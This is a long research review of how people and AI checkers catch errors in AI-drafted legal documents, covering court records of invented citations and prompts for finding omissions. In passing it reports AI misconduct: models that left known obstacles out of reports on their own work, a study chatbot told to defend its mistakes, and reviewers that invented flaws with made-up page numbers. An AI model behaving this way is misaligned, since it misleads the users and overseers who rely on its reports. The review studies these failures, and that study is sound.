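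In the fifth pattern, people noticed that something was wrong but put their doubts to the chatbot that had made the error. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed a follow-up question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They still showed high overreliance, and one wrote that after a discussion of their disagreement, the chatbot "convinced me". This result depends partly on the chatbot's instruction to defend every mistake, since a chatbot without it might have backed down.

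The study shows associations, so it can't establish that copying less would make someone notice more errors. Part of the link with copying may come from the scoring. A person who writes a short summary from scratch will leave out many of the 11 altered facts without noticing any of them, while a person who pastes the chatbot's whole summary will keep them all. The participants also knew they had to use the chatbot and that the researchers might reduce their pay if they didn't take the work seriously, which may have encouraged them to rely on the chatbot.

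### Does expertise help?

One of the few direct tests of how well readers notice errors involved physicians, who should have an advantage over lay readers because they know what the text should contain. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each one. Only one physician corrected all four.

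Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The experiment shows that professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that readers will catch errors, even when editing the text is their job. We can't tell whether the AI's style made the errors harder to spot, because no comparison group edited drafts written by people. Lay readers might do worse with the same drafts because they know less medicine. But a tenant reading a single lease that will bind her may take more care than a doctor working through 18 messages.

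The evidence from law is similar but less precise. The examiners in Karp and colleagues' Polish test also took the model-written judgments for legally valid at first, though they later failed them. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking legal research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tools can give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that does not support it, which the lawyer discovered by reading the case. A lay reader can open the same case, but may not think to do so or may not understand what the court decided.

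Trials in which law students work with AI are more informative than surveys like the one by John and colleagues, because graders can see which errors the students failed to fix.

In the first such trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4. They found that it made the students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz and other colleagues later tested two newer tools on 127 students: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved the quality of the work on four of six assignments.

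AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students who used Vincent AI submitted work with about as many hallucinations as students who had no AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. The students had legal training, so the trial suggests that trained people can produce better work with AI and still miss some of its errors. Both tools are now well behind the leading models, so newer tools may produce a different number of hallucinations.

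Another trial suggests that people also accept unhelpful changes to good work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz in which about 100 law students wrote a legal memo and then revised it with AI. Students with weaker drafts often improved them, but those with stronger drafts sometimes made them worse. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because a draft that was graded too generously will tend to score lower the next time even if the revision is no worse. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that students replaced sound passages with AI text because it read well.

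### Overrating one's own work

The tenant read the clause and, in a sense, also drafted it, since she had asked for it. People who judge work they produced with AI tend to overrate it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems that require no knowledge of law, taken from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each problem before they answered.

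On average, participants got about 13 problems right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI. But they overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study of 452 people, which had its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment, found the same pattern.

People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident in their answers but judged their performance less accurately. Low scorers usually overestimate themselves more than high scorers do (the Dunning–Kruger effect), but this difference disappeared among the AI users.

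*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers the explanation that, before AI, people could partly judge their own ability by the quality of their work. If the tenant had tried to draft an inspection clause alone, she would probably have struggled with the wording and realised that she lacked the expertise. With a chatbot, she gets a professional-looking clause at the first attempt, but its prose reflects the chatbot's abilities rather than hers. This is a plausible reading of the results, but Fernandes and colleagues tested people on logic problems, where each answer is right or wrong, rather than on drafting.

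### Why do people miss errors?

Length and stated certainty are the best-tested explanations. Steyvers and colleagues controlled both and showed each participant a mix of styles, so the differences in trust very probably came from the text itself.

Length can't explain why people preferred the model's legal advice, however, because the model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170 for the lawyers. They were also harder to read, averaging 72 on a readability scale where higher means more difficult, compared with 57 for the lawyers. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. Testing this would require giving people the same advice in simple and complex wording, which they did not do.

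The lawyers' candour may also have lowered their ratings. One lawyer told a tenant whose landlord had verbally agreed to a dog that part of the case was "a hard argument to make". The model's answer to the same question was less blunt about the difficulty. Steyvers and colleagues found that expressions of doubt lower readers' confidence, so a lawyer's accurate description of a weak case could get a lower rating than a model's answer that plays down the weakness. This explanation is also untested, and the two sets of answers differed in many other ways.

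A broader explanation, suggested by Ibrahim and colleagues, is that readers mistake fluent writing for reliable writing. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had been trained on human approval. This is consistent with the explanation, but the training changed the model's arguments as well as its style. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to put the same error in a polished text and a clumsy one.

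Lay readers may also miss errors because they have nothing to compare the text with. This probably explains much of the result in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, where people who rejected the model's answer usually chose another wrong one. But self-rated knowledge made little difference. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had a discrimination of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and both groups had a calibration error of about 29 points. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, so this is weak evidence against the explanation. The physicians are stronger evidence against it, since they presumably knew enough to correct many of the errors they missed. Readers seem to need knowledge to notice many errors, but they also have to stop and apply it.

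The last explanation is that checking takes effort, and people use chatbots mainly to save effort. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people with limited time and attention will accept a model's output when checking it would demand too much. They also cite earlier research in which people less inclined to effortful thinking overrelied more. The copying and pasting that Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded fits this account. But everyone in their study had 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether people with more time would have caught more errors.

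### How little research covers contracts

Very few studies, if any, have planted errors in contracts and tested whether lay people find them. The research on lay readers uses short legal answers, quiz questions, summaries and travel plans, and the clearest result on planted errors comes from a study of doctors. Contracts differ from all these materials because they are longer, their clauses depend on one another, and many of their worst faults are omissions.

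The nearest evidence is Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with masked contract terms, although the readers there knew where the gap was. Lay people chose the right term 71% of the time in a contract about a lawyer's contingency fee, but only 32% of the time in one about an artist, where guessing would have given 25%.

Researchers could test detection directly by giving lay people complete leases, some sound and some with a planted fault, without telling them which were which. The faults would need to include an invented statute, an outdated rule, an unenforceable waiver and a missing notice period, and each would need its own detection rate, because people could notice some far more often than others. Including sound leases would let researchers count false alarms. They could also put the same faults into leases written in the style of a lawyer, a chatbot and an amateur to measure how much a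 professional tone contributes to missed errors.

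## What do court and planning records show about errors that got through?

Courts have recorded more than two thousand cases of AI errors in legal documents. Nobody planted these errors, and the people who missed them risked losing a case. Judges often explain who noticed the problem and how, so their judgments are useful evidence about how errors are detected. The judgments are much weaker evidence about how common the errors are.

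### How many cases courts have found

The largest collection is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database the French legal researcher Charlotin started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, usually fake citations. It mostly leaves out unproven allegations and isn't meant to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

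The database held about 160 decisions in July 2025 and 1,312 by April 2026. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of that growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin found later, so the totals overstate how fast the problem has grown.

The number of cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". Liu and colleagues' citation tests don't fully fit this explanation, because false citations became more common again with GPT-5.1, but the tests didn't cover models released after late 2025.

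The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. If the figures cover the whole database, it now contains 1,406 decisions from before April 2026, but in April it listed only 1,312. In that case, Charlotin must have found nearly a hundred later, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

### Who files the false citations

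Most of the recorded cases involve people without a lawyer.

| Collection | Up to | Cases | Self-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from Charlotin's data | October 2025 | 274 | 160 (58%) |
| Canada | March 2026 | 111 | 87 (78%) |
| Canada, later count | April 2026 | 138 | 113 (82%) |
| United Kingdom | October 2026 | 100 | 64 (64%) |

In the first Canadian count, *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published decisions for the language judges use when they can't verify a case. The search found 111 decisions that flagged at least 211 invented cases. In 54 of the decisions, the court did not identify the false citations, so the true number of invented cases is probably higher. National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* gives a later count of seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the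 first three and a half months of 2026. That count ends too early to show whether Canadian cases then fell as Charlotin's did.

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), the barrister Matthew Lee attributes 18% of the entries to lawyers and puts another 18% in a mixed or unclear group. He includes suspected and disputed cases, and an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

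Macintosh Zheng argues that a person without legal training has no reason to doubt a confident, well-formatted list of cases. That is plausible, but these shares don't show that lay people make such errors more often than lawyers, as Lee notes about his own figures. Nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI, and nearly half of Lee's entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where people often appear without a lawyer.

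Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in the 114 American cases involving lawyers were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up a large share of the profession, so this figure alone does not show that they are more likely to miss errors.

### Who caught the errors

Courts catch some invented cases by looking them up. In *Parra v. United States*, a 2025 case in Charlotin's database, a man representing himself cited "Tucker v. United States, 71 Fed. Cl. 326". The court checked that citation and found the third page of a tax case with a different name. Another litigant's AI program had already produced a fake *Tucker v. United States*. The court guessed that both programs had taken the name from the Tucker Act, which gives the court its jurisdiction.

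Judges don't always check that the cases cited in their orders exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a woman asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the case by publication. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that judges in many American state courts commonly have lawyers prepare such orders.

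In her appeal, the wife pointed out the fictitious cases. The lawyer's reply did not address this, and 11 of its 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant to the argument. The appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500.

The wife had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, so the appeal court would normally have presumed that the trial judge followed the law. The two citations to fictitious cases overcame that presumption because the defect was apparent from the order itself. A misreading of a real case would have been less obvious.

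In an English prosecution, a citation to a nonexistent case went undetected for more than five months. In April 2026, a prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy, now 14, over something he allegedly did when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that her written record of the decision cited a case called *R v J* three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the record in October, and the boy's lawyers then found that *R v J* does not exist.

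A prosecutor who cited a fictitious case said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009, Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. Lawyers for the boy in the case replied that her legal propositions weren't in that decision either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the boy's challenge. His barrister accepted that several of the principles in the record were uncontroversial, and the judges found nothing wrong with the ones she disputed. An invented citation can therefore accompany a correct statement of law. The judgment does not identify the source of the citation, though the CPS had admitted in July that it put AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

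Judges can also test a citation by asking for the passage that supports it. Lawyers Weekly's *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing entirely fictitious AI generated cases* describes an appeal in which a barrister cited 12 authorities. The judge asked him to go through them in order and identify the passages that supported his argument. Some of the cases did not exist, and none of the passages he found in the others helped him.

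In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer corrected the citations in a brief without going back to the cases. He had revised the brief with an AI tool before filing it on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The corrected version he filed the next day removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements.

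For example, the corrected brief said Delaware courts recognise that the financial interests of fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, almost always align with those of the organisations they serve. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for this claim. That 2002 decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

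The defendants' lawyers caught the remaining errors too and listed them in a letter to the court. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. Anyone who checked by searching for *Perconti* would have found the case and might have believed him.

Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, but did not verify them himself before filing. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500. His clients had already won that stage of the dispute, so the false statements did not cause them to lose it.

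In three of these five cases, the opposing side caught the error, and in the other two the judge did. Five cases are too few to show how often each happens, but opponents have an obvious reason to look for mistakes and usually have lawyers with access to legal databases. Few documents outside a lawsuit are read by someone so motivated to find mistakes.

### Planning objections

In the UK, residents can object in writing to a proposed development before the local council decides whether to allow it. AI makes these objections much cheaper to produce. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) describes Objector, a service launched in late 2025 that produces objection letters, committee speeches and videos for councillors for £45.

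Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) says some AI-written objections have reportedly cited case law and appeal decisions that don't exist. It gives no examples or count, so this is evidence that such errors occur but not that they are common. The breakdown of Lee's hundred entries has no category for planning appeals.

The volume of objections may help hide errors. According to Duck, planning officers now commonly receive large numbers of nearly identical letters that make wide-ranging legal claims with little connection to the proposal. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* mentions a housing application in the Midlands that drew more than 500 objection emails. An officer with that many emails can't look up every appeal decision they cite and doesn't have to rule on each citation, so a false one may get no attention and leave no record.

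Even false or irrelevant objections can influence elected councillors, who often pay attention to how many people object. Duck warns that mass-produced letters can drown out residents with real concerns. Developers have long been able to hire consultants when most residents could not, but Duck acknowledges that AI has narrowed that gap.

A planning inspector suspected that one party to an appeal had used AI in its submissions, which ran to more than 50 pages and raised 12 separate issues. TLT's *New Welsh guidance, the use of AI in planning and other updates* quotes the inspector's decision. The inspector was suspicious of the detail, the long citations of appeal decisions and case law, and the "unusual layout and phraseology". The only named author, PK, was not a planning professional as far as the inspector knew, and the inspector thought that even a very experienced planning consultant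 would have found writing the document a significant undertaking.

The inspector knew that the author probably had no professional training, and took the document's polish as a sign of AI. That is a reasonable inference about who wrote it, but polish doesn't show whether the content was right. The passages TLT quotes don't identify any false citation or wrong statement of policy.

The inspector also couldn't prove the suspicion. The inspector wrote that undeclared use of AI would have been unreasonable behaviour, which can lead to an order to pay costs, partly because the other side had to answer so many points. But the inspector gave PK's side "the benefit of some substantial doubt" and made no costs order.

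Developers and their advisers use AI too, for planning statements, heritage assessments and assessments of a scheme's financial viability. Duck expects a significant legal claim to arise eventually from an AI-assisted submission that nobody checked properly, but doesn't cite one. An applicant's mistake may be harder to find than an objector's invented precedent. For instance, someone would need local price data to notice that a viability assessment understated the likely sale price of the flats.

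### From a count to a rate

A case reaches one of these collections only after several things have happened:

number of recorded cases = documents written with AI × share with an error × chance that someone notices × chance that a court writes about it × chance that the collector finds the decision.

Very different error rates can therefore produce the same count. Suppose people file 20,000 AI-assisted documents, 10% contain an invented case, and a fifth of those end up in the collection. The collection then has 400 entries. It would also have 400 if people filed 80,000 documents, 1% contained an invented case, and half of those were recorded, even though the error rate would be ten times lower.

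Researchers have only recently begun to estimate how many court filings contain AI writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, in four American state courts. The researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing, then estimated the share of complaints that looked more like those filings than like ones from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined in 2026.

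That estimate depends heavily on method. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their method to be conservative, but filings that courts have already caught may not resemble the ones that nobody questioned. Even a perfect estimate of AI use wouldn't give an error rate, which would require checking a random sample of filings, including those that nobody questioned.

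### Errors that leave no record

The collections also misrepresent which errors are most common. Suppose 100 filings cite an invented case and another 100 misdescribe a real one. If courts and opponents catch 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, 86% of the recorded errors will be invented cases, although the two errors were equally common.

Charlotin's entries fit this pattern. Of 35 consecutive entries dated 26 June to 9 July 2025, 32 list at least one fabricated source, and only two list misrepresentation alone. But 16 of the 32 also list a misrepresented source. Perhaps careless filings tend to contain both kinds of error. Courts also probably notice many of the misrepresentations only because an invented case made them read the rest more closely. If so, a filing that misdescribes real cases but invents none has a good chance of getting through.

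If better models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of recorded cases would fall faster than the number of errors. Charlotin's quarterly figures don't show whether a fall came from this or from a general improvement.

Some people also hide that their errors came from AI. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who filed fabricated quotations and misstated what cases had decided. He told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not mention that the errors came from an AI tool. The department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Without that investigation, people might have blamed the errors on ordinary carelessness.

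Contract errors are even less likely to appear in these records, because the parties sign contracts in private and no judge reads them first. The tenant's landlord benefits from the missing notice period and has no reason to point it out. After he let himself in on that Sunday morning, she might complain, put up with it or move out, and none of these would create a public record.

If she did go to court, the judge would need to decide what notice the law requires, and might never learn that a chatbot wrote the clause. Even if the judge found out, a missing notice period would not fit any kind of error that Charlotin records.

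## Can a better prompt expose the flaws in a document?

Before signing, the tenant could have asked the chatbot to check its own clause. To do this, people commonly ask the model for a confidence figure or a list of uncertain points, tell it to attack the draft, or present the draft as someone else's work. Each prompt can bring out problems that the first answer didn't mention, but the evidence suggests that none of them reveals omissions well. Listing what the document should contain and having the model check each item works better, though even this misses most omissions.

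### Asking for a number

The tenant can use confidence scores to decide which clauses to check first only if faulty clauses get lower scores than sound ones. They often don't, as with Meta AI's mistakes on Indian contract law.

Scoring the whole document doesn't help much either. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the study of AI-written clinical notes. A model compared each note with a transcript of the consultation and scored it from 0 to 10, and low scores were treated as warnings. The best of the four prompts they tried flagged 8.3% of the notes that had something missing and 6.5% of the sound ones, so a low score is very weak evidence that a note is incomplete.

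### Asking what the model is unsure of

A model may run into a problem while it works and leave it out of the result. A direct request could bring the problem out, and OpenAI's experience with its coding agent, Codex, suggests that this can work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two models it released that November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. An agent might, for example, not mention a missing file that blocked part of the job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

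The agent in those tests had already met the obstacles, so the instructions only had to get it to report them. The tenant's chatbot may never have looked up the notice rule, so it may have had no obstacle to report. She might learn more by asking which country's law the clause assumes and which rules the chatbot looked up, because those questions are about what it did. This is a guess based on the coding result, and nobody seems to have tested it on leases.

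A model asked to list whatever is missing from a document finds few of the gaps. Fox and colleagues wrote the best single prompt they could, with eight worked examples, and had the model list any critical omissions. It flagged 9.6% of the notes with something missing and only 0.9% of the sound ones. An omission it listed was therefore usually worth following up, but it missed about nine in ten of the incomplete notes.

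### Asking for an attack

Another approach is to tell the model to act as the other side's lawyer and find every weakness. This should counteract its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and a dedicated critic can find many flaws. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reports that the Reviewer2 system found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews.

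But a model told to find faults may report some even when the document is sound. *Hallucinated scepticism* (Guttenbeil, 2026) draws on the experience of a lawyer who regularly asks AI to attack strong documents. The "weaknesses" it reported were often points the document had already addressed, and sometimes the same reply had praised them as strengths. Guttenbeil suggests that "I can't find a real flaw" is like a blank exam answer, which the usual right-or-wrong scoring trains models to avoid.

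Researchers have measured how often AI reviewers report false flaws, mostly outside law. In PRISM, at least 3.6% of the flaws reported by Reviewer2 were invalid, as were at least 16.2% of those reported by another system, CycleReviewer. *CP-SynC* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 found fault with 28.3% of a set of correct solutions to constraint problems, a type of problem that includes timetabling. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) concludes that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. Asking those reviewers to give their reasoning before their verdict improved them more than any other change tested, and anyone can add that request to a prompt.

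*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested reviewers on a task closer to legal work, checking whether the clauses cited in an answer were still in force. One reviewer, Gemma, flagged 31% of the faulty answers and 43% of the matching correct ones. When the researchers reworded the status line that accompanied each clause, those figures rose to 41% and 48%. The comparison covered only nine clauses, too few to show whether the new wording helped. With both wordings, Gemma flagged a larger share of the correct answers than of the faulty ones, so its warnings were no sign that an answer was wrong.

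In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro invented errors when asked to find real ones. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". The model found 3 of 6 errors when it checked one paper at a time and 18 of 30 in two small batches. In six batches of eight papers, it found only 4 of 144 and reported phrases that were not in any of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave a page number and an explanation for each invented phrase.

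The model had to fetch the papers from links, so it may never have read most of them. The test also used only one model and one run at each size. It shows that an invented report can look exactly like a real one, but not how often models invent faults in a document that someone pastes into the chat.

A model's unexpected criticisms are sometimes correct. Parekh and colleagues cite earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who had experts plant inconsistencies in long technical documents. Models also flagged passages the experts had not altered, and most of those were genuine errors in the originals. Someone has to read and understand the passage to tell a real error from an invented one.

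Guttenbeil can dismiss a bad criticism, but a lay reader who asks a chatbot about a sound contract may believe the flaws it invents and start a dispute over them. Invented flaws also waste the time of the people who have to investigate them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the widely used software project curl stopped offering rewards for finding security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. Adding more critics may not help. In the paper's own project, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against each finding, endorsed a security flaw that a single practical test showed did not exist.

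Guttenbeil recommends telling the model that "no genuine weakness" is an acceptable answer, and making it quote the passage it objects to. Both suggestions come from experience rather than measurement, but quoting lets a program or a reader search the document to check that the passage exists. That check would have caught the telepathic squirrel. Quoting doesn't help with the tenant's lease, because a missing notice period has no passage to quote. A model that follows the quoting rule strictly might even drop a correct warning about the missing period.

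Guttenbeil's main technique is to dispute the model's criticisms for three to five rounds, until it drops the invented ones. Models tend to agree with users, so a model may also drop a valid criticism under pressure. An expert can tell when that has happened, but a lay reader like the tenant could easily argue the chatbot out of a correct warning.

### Saying that someone else wrote it

Models rate an answer lower when it appears to come from the user, so pasting the draft into a new conversation should make the model more critical. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which models struggle to correct errors in their own output. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models also give right answers lower ratings when they appear to come from the user, so a more critical model isn't necessarily better at finding errors.

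The way the tenant describes the clause may matter too. If she writes "My landlord's lawyer wrote this," she hints that she wants criticism, which could lead the model to invent more faults. "This is a clause from a lease" is probably safer because it reveals less about what she wants, though no tests appear to have compared the two wordings on legal documents.

This prompt is also unlikely to reveal omissions. In the study by Fox and colleagues, models checked notes they had not written, so they already had any advantage of reading someone else's work. They still missed most of the omissions.

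### Why a missing fact is hard to find

Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes. Both notes in a pair described the same consultation, but one contained a single planted error. In 298 pairs, the error was an omission, such as leaving out a patient's allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202, the researchers had added or altered something. They measured how often a checker scored the flawed note worse than the one without the error. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5.

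They tested eight versions of an ordinary checking prompt on 495 of the pairs. The versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The lowest score was no better than chance, even though the checker had the full transcript and each note had a complete counterpart for comparison.

Rewording the prompt mostly changed how often the checkers flagged notes, whether or not the notes had errors. When a yes-or-no checker was also told to look for missing information, the share of notes with an omission that it flagged rose from 10% to 40%, but its false alarms rose from 9% to 32%. Asking the same question eight times and combining the answers improved the omission score by at most about 0.05. An automated search for better prompts found none that did clearly better on new notes.

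One change to the prompt's wording raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms. Fox and colleagues added an explicit instruction to report omissions, which the original prompt had not mentioned. They did not consider the result usable because 12.1% of sound notes still got a warning.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a much simpler task. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on code.

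The task became much easier when the researchers added lines instead of removing them. Three models had to find inserted Harry Potter sentences, and they scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text as it writes. The model can attend to the tokens in an added sentence, but a deleted sentence leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

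This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier for almost any reader. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and numbers. This is more worrying for contracts, because a lease with one missing term is at that difficult end.

The models tested in AbsenceBench are now old, and a current model that can run code could presumably write the short program needed to solve the task, which only has to compare the two texts line by line. But neither the tenant nor a chatbot checking her lease has a complete original to compare it with. Fox and colleagues' checkers had a transcript of a conversation rather than an earlier copy of the note, so they had to work out which facts belonged in the note before they could notice that one was missing.

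### Listing what should be there

Fox and colleagues got better results by splitting the question "Is anything missing?" into many small ones:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note should contain.
2. A second pass removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. A checker decides whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

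The other successful method uses a single prompt, found by the automated search, that tells the model to do both the listing and the checking. The prompt seemed no better than the others during the search, when the model had to answer without reasoning first. Once the model could reason at length, it could carry out the instructions. The researchers treated any score below 10 out of 10 as a warning.

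The table's two middle columns show how well each checker distinguished a flawed note from its twin, and the last two show how often it flagged a note shown alone.

| Checker | Added or altered content | Omissions | Flagged, notes with an omission | Flagged, sound notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary prompt | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List-then-check in steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
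| List-then-check in one prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary checker scored 0.57 on omissions. It scored 0.63 when it had the list but still gave one overall score. A checker that gave a separate verdict on each listed fact scored 0.79.

How the system combines those verdicts also matters. A note that lacks one of its 38 required facts is still 97% complete, so its average stays high despite the omission. At the same rate of false alarms, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes in that smaller set, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%.

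The step-by-step method did badly on added and altered content, because an invented finding doesn't remove anything from the list. Anyone using it would need a separate check for false statements. Both methods also failed when a note had lost its main record of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the step-by-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

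Fox works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and the step-by-step method is the team's own design. Fox, a doctor, also judged ten disagreements between that method and an ordinary checker, and sided with the new method every time. Fox did not know which checker had produced which answer, but an outside doctor's judgment would have been more convincing.

The finding that ordinary checkers miss omissions is easier to trust, because it includes a poor result for Composo's own production checker, which scored 0.52 on omissions. Two of the prompts also showed the same weakness when run on another company's model. Fox and colleagues have released their notes, prompts and results, so others can check both findings.

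The detection rates are less certain than the comparison between methods, because the researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some results. On 261 notes from commercial AI products, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the step-by-step method and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of these alarms may have been real omissions that an earlier review had missed. With a new cut-off chosen for these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. Setting a cut-off this way requires enough documents that someone has already checked, which a company might have but the tenant, with one lease, does not.

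### How this might work for a lease

Nobody appears to have tested list-then-check on leases, so this example is only an illustration. The tenant would first need a list of what the inspection clause should contain. In the clinical study, the list came from the transcript, which a lease doesn't have. If the chatbot writes the list from memory and gets the notice rule wrong, the list will have the same gap as the lease. Safer sources would be official guidance for tenants, a government model lease if there is one where she lives, or a housing adviser.

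She would then ask about each item separately and have the chatbot quote the words that satisfy it, or answer "absent".

| The clause should state | Words in the clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why the landlord may enter | "for the purposes of inspection and repair" | Present |
| At what times | "at all reasonable times" | Present, but vague |
| At least 24 hours' written notice | None | Absent |
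| What happens in an emergency | None | Absent |

Requiring a quotation helps here because the chatbot has to produce words that show a term is present. The third item also needs to include the full rule. If it were just "notice", a clause that gave the tenant one hour's notice by text message would pass.

The tenant should decide which items are essential before she sees the answers, and hold off on signing if any of them is missing. She should also read the quotations herself. For example, another part of the lease might say that "any notice of entry" must go to the tenant's email address. A chatbot could count that as a notice requirement, although the clause only says where to send a notice and doesn't oblige the landlord to give one.

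### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 300 of 1,000 documents lack something important and the other 700 are sound. If the step-by-step method worked as well on them as it did on the clinical notes, it would flag about 74 of the 300 incomplete documents (24.6%) and 19 of the 700 sound ones (2.7%). That leaves about 907 without a flag, of which about 226 are incomplete. For a document that gets a clean report, the risk is

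$$\frac{0.30 \times (1 - 0.246)}{0.30 \times (1 - 0.246) + 0.70 \times (1 - 0.027)} = \frac{0.226}{0.907} \approx 25\%$$

Before the check, the risk was 30%. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods.

| Checker | Documents with a clean report | Of these, incomplete | Risk after a clean report | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary prompt | 930 | 275 | 30% | 35% |
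| List-then-check in steps | 907 | 226 | 25% | 80% |
| List-then-check in one prompt | 846 | 189 | 22% | 72% |

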